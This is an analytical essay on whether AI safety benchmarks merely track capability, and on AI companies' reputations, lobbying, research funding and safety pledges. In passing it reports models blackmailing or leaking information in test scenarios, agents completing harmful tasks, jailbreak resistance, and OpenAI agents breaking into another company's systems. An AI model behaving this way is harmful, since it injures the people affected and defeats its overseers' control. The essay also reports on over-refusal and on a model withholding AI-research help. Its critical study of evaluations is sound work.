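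The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because the model's accuracy may hardly change. Researchers could agree to use it only in that way, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such agreements last. Researchers working on image classifiers had earlier proposed robustness scores that corrected for general ability, but later projects moved away from them. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer measures like RMS error that exclude accuracy from the start.

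TruthfulQA has a similar problem. Scores on the multiple-choice version had an 81.2% correlation with capabilities. The correlation was only 32.8% when models wrote their own answers and a judge scored only whether they were true, but a model can do well on that version by saying "I have no comment". When the answers also had to be informative, the correlation was 72.9%.

### Objections and replies

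A correlation across models can't show that capability causes better safety scores. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training, and either could explain the scores. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* raised this objection and added that the correlations could change sign. For instance, if developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, safety scores on WMDP would start to rise with capability. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusually heavy safety training.

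adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish a cause and may not hold for later models. He defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow. He also thought the method made most sense for models trained in the same way, or even from the same family, which would remove some of the differences in safety training.

Ren and colleagues also examined 27 base models, which developers had not yet trained to act as chat assistants, and the results partly test the objection. Among these models, the correlation with capabilities was 70.3% for ETHICS, 69.7% for TruthfulQA and 80.4% for GPQA, so later safety training can't be the main reason for those results. It probably did affect resistance to jailbreaks. For human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models, as one would expect if safety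 training made the most capable models better at refusing.

Another commenter asked about the size of the differences between scores, which a rank correlation ignores. If five models score 50, 50.5, 51, 51.5 and 52 on a safety benchmark, in exact order of capability, the correlation is 100% even though the scores span only two points. If a new safety method then adds 20 points, nobody could mistake that for the effect of a slightly more capable model. adamk accepted that such a benchmark would usually be hard to use for safetywashing and said the paper could have explained this better.

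The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only 26 models. Ren and colleagues describe one bias benchmark's correlation of 33.2% as low, but a common approximation puts its 95% range at roughly −6% to 64%, so with other models it might well have landed above their 40% threshold. The high correlations are more secure. By the same approximation, MT-Bench's 78.7% has a range of about 58% to 90%. The true ranges are probably wider, because related models tend to behave alike.

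The hardest objection is that a property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. A medical chatbot that stops giving dangerous advice because it has learned more medicine is safer to use. adamk and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that capabilities researchers will improve such properties anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that would otherwise remain. Their argument assumes that ordinary progress will improve these properties in time. If a model becomes able to help with a biological attack before it is reliable enough to control, a more reliable successor will come too late to protect the people already exposed to that risk.

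A high correlation can even be a sign of success. adamk and colleagues hope researchers will find training methods that make safety properties improve along with capability, which would raise the correlation they measure. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the benchmark never measured safety or researchers have solved the safety problem it measures. In either case, a higher score on that benchmark is poor evidence that a developer did anything beyond making its model more capable.

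### Tests on newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked, across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, ranked the models similarly. They set aside four benchmarks on which the best and the median model scored almost the same, and four more whose results depended on the answer format.

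Benchmarks in the same capability group mostly correlated with each other, but safety benchmarks in the same group often didn't. Two benchmarks presented as measures of refusal, or two presented as measures of bias, could have a correlation near zero or below it. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with others in their own group, which supports the 2024 findings. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. The overall findings held when Desai and colleagues separately analysed the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 from after it.

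Scores on benchmarks that use a language model to judge written answers resembled one another more than scores on benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing. A company that does well on several model-judged benchmarks may therefore have a model whose answers suit that kind of judge. But safety benchmarks can disagree without being badly made, because they may measure different problems under the same name, such as bias in hiring advice and bias in jokes.

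In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores. More capable models were better at customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safe behaviour in those scenarios was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 after Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.08 before the expansion and 0.34 after it. The samples are too small to establish that either relationship changed, but neither result suggests that capability reliably brings safety. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety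 depending on which company had made them.

One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct. Its score is

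2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

which is better than five of the 21 real models managed. F1 also had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, so here too the choice of score decides how much a benchmark seems to depend on capability. After testing only nine models, Wang and colleagues had put that last figure at 0.85.

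AgentHarm, another of the four, gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much they complete, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Among the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89), but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. A developer who chose a model by its AgentHarm score could end up with one that is just incompetent at causing harm or useless for detecting it.

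### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Researchers call a test valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A safety benchmark can be uncorrelated with capability and still be invalid. For example, a benchmark that gave models random scores would be independent of capability but useless for measuring safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

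Safety is harder to define than mathematical ability. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks depend on context and on judgements about how a model should behave, while capability benchmarks more often have a clearly correct answer. A detailed answer about drug doses could help a nurse save a patient or help a poisoner. Refusal tests reward a model for withholding the answer, while over-refusal tests penalise it for refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher scores on refusal tests tended to have lower scores on over-refusal tests. A company that reports only its refusal scores can therefore make excessive caution look like safety progress, even though its model has become no more capable.

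*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. It also found that 68% tested isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Such tests would miss a user who talks a model into something over an hour, or an agent that does damage on its twentieth step.

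Poor statistics add to the uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, in which only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these measures, a reader can't tell whether a model's two-point lead in safety would appear again if the test were repeated.

Combining several benchmarks doesn't necessarily help. HELM Safety, for example, averages five benchmarks into one score that people commonly treat as a measure of a model's safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that before averaging benchmarks, researchers should check whether each one measures a single real property. If one benchmark mostly measures reasoning and another mostly measures caution, a company can raise the average by improving either.

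### Bias scores in system cards

Developers still use at least one of the disputed benchmarks, BBQ, in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. BBQ tests for social bias with short passages about people. In its ambiguous questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer. In a typical one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a biased model might say John. In the disambiguated questions, the passage does contain the answer, so a model mainly has to read carefully.

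BBQ's designers added the disambiguated questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the disambiguated questions had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. They criticised Google DeepMind for presenting the disambiguated scores as safety results in its 2024 report on the Gemma models, although BBQ's designers had explained what those questions were for.

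Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial model releases. They also found that it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). Even the question about Maria and John is partly a reasoning test, since either bias or bad reasoning could lead a model to answer "John". If a company's next model has higher BBQ accuracy, the company may have reduced the model's bias or only improved its reasoning. Results for the same model before and after training against bias would help readers tell which.

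## Reputation management: what safety work does for a company's standing

Safety work serves as reputation management whenever it makes customers, staff, investors or regulators trust a company more. A good safety score can do this even if it mostly reflects the model's general ability. This definition depends only on the effect, so the company may be sincere. A hospital that publishes its infection rates out of conviction still attracts patients if the rates are low.

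### Ethics washing, hype and regulatory capture

Critics use several other terms for companies that benefit from talk of safety, and each makes a stronger accusation.

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics as a substitute for better conduct or for regulation. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies offer ethical guidelines partly to avoid binding law. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on a European Union expert group on AI, wrote in 2019 that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time. He complained that the group had given up its "red lines", meaning uses of AI it would have ruled out completely. Elettra Bietti warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) against the opposite mistake of dismissing all moral argument about technology as a corporate trick.

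Hype about danger means exaggerating how harmful a product could be, which makes the product seem powerful. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to favour established companies, for example by backing a licence that only a large firm can afford.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can hack into banks. If the claim is true and banks hire the developer because it was frank, the developer has improved its reputation honestly. If the claim is false, the announcement is hype. If the developer then sets up a powerless ethics board to head off a law, it is ethics washing. Helping to write a law that shuts out smaller rivals would be regulatory capture.

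| Term | What has to be true | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation management | People trust the company more because of its safety work | Surveys, hiring and sales |
| Ethics washing | Talk of ethics replaces better conduct or delays a law | The company's conduct and lobbying |
| Hype about danger | The company overstates what its product can do | Independent tests of the product |
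| Regulatory capture | The rules favour established companies | The text of the rules and who has to follow them |

### What a reputation for safety buys

Skilled researchers can choose their employer, and some care how the employer behaves. Rob Wiblin of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours says AI companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was gambling with people's lives, and Mowshowitz quotes an engineer who resigned from Google because his team's chips would speed up AI.

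Staff don't always side with caution, though. Eadicicco and Goldman (2026), in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, recall that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 because it feared he was moving too fast. So many employees threatened to leave that the board rehired him within days. The employees may have acted partly out of loyalty or to protect the value of their shares. Companies could measure how a safety scandal affects recruitment by comparing the share of candidates who accept job offers before and after it, but they have little reason to publish the results.

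Anthropic's emphasis on safety has helped it win business customers, who want a supplier whose product won't embarrass them or leak their data. But the same emphasis can lose sales. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use or lose a $200 million contract, and Anthropic refused. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

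Customers can also believe that a company is careful about catastrophes and still distrust it as a business partner. According to Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, startup founders and software executives began turning to cheaper models after Anthropic released products that competed with those of other companies, including one of its partners. Help Net Security's *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?* (2026) argues that Anthropic built its brand on trust and then weakened the verifiable promises that had earned it. The article is one commentator's opinion and gives no figures on whether security professionals changed suppliers.

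Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The phrase means the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it can't promise to achieve that purpose. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* notes that risks fill 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of the rocket company SpaceX. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Companies have a legal motive to include them, because shareholders who lose money may sue over a danger the company concealed.

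People disagree about whether Anthropic used the prospectus to advertise danger or to play it down. The Los Angeles Times columnist found the warnings remarkable, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had understated both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because the columnist was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic usually says. It would be odd for Anthropic to tone down talk of extinction for investors if it believed that such talk sold shares.

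Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what investors think of safety. On 18 November, the day before trading began, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre had joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in a statement attacking Anthropic's safety branding. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares that evening at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. They opened 34% higher the next day. Investors may have rejected the criticism, or they may have cared more that revenue had grown by 47% in three months.

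Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can run event studies of its safety announcements. They would estimate how the shares normally move with the market, then subtract the expected movement from the actual one on the day of an announcement. If the shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% in the market, and they fall 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, the unexplained change is −3.5%. Anthropic's postponement of training on 30 November is an obvious case to study, but OpenAI responded within hours, so the effects of the two announcements would be hard to separate. An event study would also need many announcements, because any single day may bring other news.

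A reputation for safety can bring a company both influence and trouble with regulators. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says that federal policymakers asked what the company's safety proposals would look like as a bill. But *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that White House staff had come to see the company as an obstacle. In June 2026, the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

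### The argument that warnings are marketing

Many sceptics think AI companies talk about danger to sell their products. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies gain from warning people about their own products.
2. They would not issue the warnings if they did not gain from them.
3. The warnings are therefore no evidence of danger.

Parmy Olson argues for the first premise in her Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. She points out that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous in 2019 and later released it with no visible harm, and that Anthropic announced the dangers of Claude Mythos Preview with a slick video while preparing to sell shares. She also cites research since the 1940s on how admitting a weakness can make an argument more persuasive.

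In the best-known of those experiments, during the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One version gave only the arguments for that view, and another also included arguments against it. The two-sided version worked better on soldiers who had disagreed at the start and on those who had finished high school, while the one-sided version worked better on those who already agreed.

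That helps to explain why a frank company might persuade a sceptical buyer. But Hovland's soldiers weren't buying anything, and admitting that an argument has weaknesses is very different from announcing that a product might kill people. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues the opposite, that a company which voices a fear about itself does worse than one that says nothing. Researchers could test both views by showing purchasing managers the same AI product with and without a warning from its maker, and asking what they would pay.

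Even if warnings do sell products, the conclusion needs a strong version of the second premise, that companies would be just as likely to issue warnings if the danger were imaginary. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that its maker would issue a warning 90% of the time whether it was dangerous or not. The warning is then no evidence of danger, and the estimate stays at 20%. If the maker would warn only 45% of the time about a harmless model, the warning doubles the odds of danger, and the estimate rises to 33%. The commercial motive doesn't lower the reader's original estimate in either case.

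Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the sceptics in October 2026 with three arguments. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, also warn of catastrophe. LeCun runs an AI company and says he isn't worried, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing.

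This is Alexander's best argument, because the survey is evidence even for a reader who distrusts everything the companies say. But researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer survey questions about it, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects.

Some of the outsiders are also less independent than they look. The Stanford Review traced funding, former jobs and friendships that connect Anthropic's leaders with several groups that called for a slowdown in 2026, and claims that the groups' campaign was orchestrated. The ties show that the people involved knew each other and often shared donors, but not that a company directed the campaign. People who agree about a danger would tend to work together anyway. Still, the ties are a good reason not to count each group as a separate source of evidence, though they matter much less for a survey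 of conference authors.

Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Elon Musk, who now runs an AI company, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. These statements are hard to explain as advertising, because the products did not exist yet. Commercial advantage could still affect when the leaders repeat the warnings now, or which dangers they emphasise.

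The third argument is that using warnings as a marketing plot would be foolish, and events in 2026 offer it some support. Telling the public that a model is dangerous gives governments a reason to restrict it, and Anthropic lost the use of its best models for weeks after officials learned of a way around their safeguards. Mowshowitz cites polling in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted AI development slowed or stopped. But a company could still use warnings as marketing even if doing so were foolish. A warning might also impress business customers and investors while frightening everyone else, so its unpopularity with the public doesn't prove that the company loses from it overall.

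Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage their staff from talking publicly about catastrophe. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released interviews about these risks with people from AI companies, most of whom had already left. He attributes the shortage of current employees mainly to cultural pressure, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that if the companies wanted to spread fear, they would let their most worried employees speak.

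The observation is useful, but a company that uses warnings as marketing would also want to control them. An executive can pair a frightening claim with assurances about safeguards, whereas an unhappy engineer might say that the safeguards don't work. Current staff also aren't completely silent. According to The Stanford Review, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the government to slow down automated AI development.

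### Sincere and useful at once

People often hold beliefs that are both sincere and commercially useful, but the marketing argument assumes that a belief must be one or the other. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American companies are calling for a slower pace out of both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". She finds the timing suspicious because Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are undercutting American prices. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that such models were about four months behind the leading closed ones.

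Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, thinks sincerity can be an advantage. In his account, believing in its own commitment to safety lets Anthropic pursue its business aggressively and even defy the government. If its staff think the world is safer when Anthropic leads, every sale seems to serve the mission. A sincere company might therefore not notice when it was choosing profit over safety, as a cynical one would. This account of motivated reasoning is plausible but hard to test, because a company that really did make the world safer by leading would behave in much the same way.

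Outsiders can judge a claim separately from whoever makes it. For example, independent testers can check a company's claim that its model can break into software, and lawyers can read the draft of a law the company recommends.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework that called for mandatory testing and for government powers to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of locking in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that was based on the framework and that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft is a useful test of the first accusation, regulatory capture, because anyone can compare its text with the company's warnings and with other bills.

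The draft would require leading developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes its other main terms:

- The government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent danger that it would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do damage worth over $1 billion.
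- The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.
- Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C.
- Independent evaluators would inspect the companies, which could pay them directly as long as the pay didn't depend on the results.
- Federal rules would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

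Wiblin adds that the government would have to prove that no milder measure would work, and that a stop order would expire after 45 days.

The draft is a poor fit for the familiar form of regulatory capture, which burdens small rivals with costs that large firms can easily pay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the June framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California safety law, in 2025, it likewise praised the law's exemptions for startups, which it said should not bear unnecessary burdens.

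Critics of the draft were worried about another form of capture, in which an industry gets a regulator too weak to restrain it. Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the bill would leave people less protected than they are under existing law, because states would lose powers and the federal government would face an "absurdly high bar". Alex Bores, a New York politician, pointed out that Anthropic's own June framework had opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who was more positive, called the draft pretty reasonable and more than other leading companies had offered, but weaker in important respects than the FRONTIER Act, a bill two members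 of Congress had introduced in July. He also criticised the lack of government licences for evaluators, because without them companies could choose the least demanding evaluator.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces much of Cimino's defence. Cimino said the draft put existing ideas into legal language for a small number of offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He said the damage threshold came from Californian law, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard because a government could abuse the power to halt a model. Companies would remain liable for harm, he said, and the government would keep its other national security powers. The draft also went further than the framework in one way, by letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Cimino promised to revise the section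 on state law and to look for ways to stop companies shopping for lenient evaluators.

Fear of government abuse is a serious defence of the draft. The administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February, and Wiblin, one of the draft's critics, says he understands why the company wouldn't want to give the same officials broad discretion. But this fear doesn't explain the draft's limits on the states. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, which would provide an alternative if Anthropic mistrusts one administration. He also notes that a clause in the leaked text mentions the states' power to halt dangerous models, apparently to remove it, but isn't connected to the part that would remove it.

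Anthropic's record on state law is also evidence against a simple account of regulatory capture. In 2025 it angered the White House by lobbying Congress to reject a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported a state safety bill that OpenAI objected to. A company that only wanted weak rules would have had no reason to do either. But Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so its influence is growing along with its financial interests.

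The draft therefore gives some support to the charge that Anthropic wanted regulation on terms it could accept, but little to the charge that it wanted to shut out small competitors. It also counts against the idea that the company exaggerates danger to obtain strict rules, since critics attacked the rules as too lax. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but according to Wiblin he called it a communication problem. A revised draft would be better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than that explanation, particularly if it let states halt dangerous models.

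### Who pays for research, and what researchers study

A company can also influence what people know about AI by choosing which research to fund. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, after studies had linked smoking to cancer, American tobacco companies published a statement in newspapers across the country promising to support research into smoking and health, and set up a body to fund it. The Abdallas argue that such funding can make a company look responsible, influence universities' decisions, affect which questions scientists ask, and help the company find sympathetic academics. They also found that more than half of the AI professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

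Such ties don't show that anyone's findings are wrong. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the conclusions of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The Abdallas made no such comparison for AI, and the analogy with tobacco is imperfect because company researchers have published many alarming results about their own models. A similar test for AI would compare how company-funded and independent researchers answer the same question, such as whether a safety method works.

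Funding can skew what a field studies even if every study is honest. Suppose ten researchers want to study AI, five of them interested in models that deceive their developers and five in chatbots that people find addictive. If a company funds four from the first group and one from the second, the public will soon know much more about deception than about addiction.

Published papers suggest which safety topics companies pay attention to. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on three topics that they thought companies would also have little incentive to pursue later: "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it), safety by design (building systems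 that are safe from the start), and the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Anthropic has since published several studies of model organisms, so that forecast was partly wrong. The gap on interacting systems looks more serious after July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI agents worked together to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which also compared citations, found that company safety research increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release, while research on problems after release, such as bias, has declined. It also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, copyright and addictive features. The pattern fits companies' interests, since work before release improves the product, while evidence of harm afterwards could help people who sue. OpenAI already faces lawsuits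 claiming that its products led young people to harm themselves, which it denies. But the counts can't show why a company left a topic alone. Companies may leave some work unpublished because it would help attackers, and a safety team that expects catastrophe may sincerely consider copyright less urgent.

Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps without the companies' data. Companies can also decide what their models will help with. In 2026 some researchers complained that Anthropic had released a powerful model that would not answer questions about AI research. A company spokeswoman said the restrictions were necessary to keep models safe and stop adversaries from using them to create severe risks.

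## Safety commitments and whether they bind

A careless company can promise to pause dangerous work as easily as a careful one. Economists call a statement that requires no sacrifice "cheap talk". A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because it requires a sacrifice that an uncommitted company would not make. Most safety promises by AI companies fall between the two, and their value depends largely on what happens to a company that breaks them.

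### When a pledge separates careful companies from careless ones

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $10 million to any AI company, and a company can earn it by pledging to pause whenever its safeguards fall short. Keeping the pledge would cost a careful company $1 million, because its safeguards are usually ready in time. It would cost a careless company $15 million. A company that breaks the pledge has a 10% chance of getting caught and losing $20 million in fines and cancelled contracts, so breaking it costs $2 million on average.

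Both the careful company and the careless company make the pledge. The careful one keeps it and gains $9 million, while the careless one plans to break it and expects to gain $8 million. A customer who thought that half of all companies were careful therefore has no reason to change that estimate after hearing the pledge.

If the chance of getting caught rises to 60%, breaking the pledge costs $12 million on average. The careless company now loses money whether it keeps its word or breaks it, so it says nothing, and the customer can trust any company that makes the pledge. In general, the pledge separates the two companies when

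*K*(careful) < *R* < the smaller of *K*(careless) and *qF*

where *K* is the cost of keeping the pledge, *R* is the value of the reputation, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the loss that follows.

A safety pledge binds a company only if breaking it puts more at stake than the reputation the pledge earned, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of older goodwill. If a company that gets caught loses only the $10 million that the pledge earned it, it ends up no worse off than if it had never made the pledge. Vague wording also weakens a pledge because nobody can prove a breach. So does letting the company rewrite the pledge, because it can do so before keeping it becomes expensive.

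In the example, a company's carefulness is fixed, but a company that makes a promise sincerely may become less careful if its rivals have caught up two years later.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI set a goal of solving the problem within four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The promise looked like evidence that OpenAI was serious, because chips running safety experiments can't also serve customers or train the next product.

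The wording of the 20% promise was ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough chips for 100 units of computing a year. The promise could mean 20 units every year, or 20 units spread over four years, which is 5 a year. If the company's supply then grew to 400 units a year, the team's share would be 5% on the first reading and about 1% on the second. OpenAI gave outsiders no schedule and no way to check whether it kept the promise.

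In December 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team published experiments on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. Fortune then reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving the 20% share of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

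OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members into its other research groups, and put John Schulman in charge of alignment research. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and wrote that it was committed to doing it. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended its record of preparing for safe deployment, but neither gave a figure for the team's chips. Fortune's sources were anonymous, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but Leike's public complaint supports their account. Spreading safety researchers across a company can be sensible, but it makes a promise to give one team a fixed share of chips impossible to check.

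The public learned of the shortfall only because people left and talked, which OpenAI had made risky. Vox reported in the same month that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the requirement. In the terms of the example, both the chance of getting caught and the penalty were low. OpenAI suffered bad publicity and lost respected researchers, but nobody could fine it or make it hand over the chips.

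### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

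Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined the nearer safety levels in detail and left the more distant ones mostly blank. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the rewritten policy, Anthropic explained that it had hoped the original would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and encourage rivals to adopt similar rules. It had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic expected that the highest levels might require more than one company could do, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then.

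Anthropic's safety policy partly worked. The company developed filters that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons to meet the third of its safety levels, which it activated in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic announcing its own, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging these changes, though companies and lawmakers had other reasons to act.

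Even the success in 2025 came with a revision. About a week before activating the third level, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements it was about to have to meet, so that they no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the systems that process its models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research criticised the timing. The commitment still required engineering work and annoyed some customers.

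Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. It gave three reasons:

- Its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
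- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it split the policy into measures it plans to take whatever others do and measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. Every three to six months it will publish a report on the risks of its models, and in some circumstances outside experts will review the report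 with few or no redactions. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

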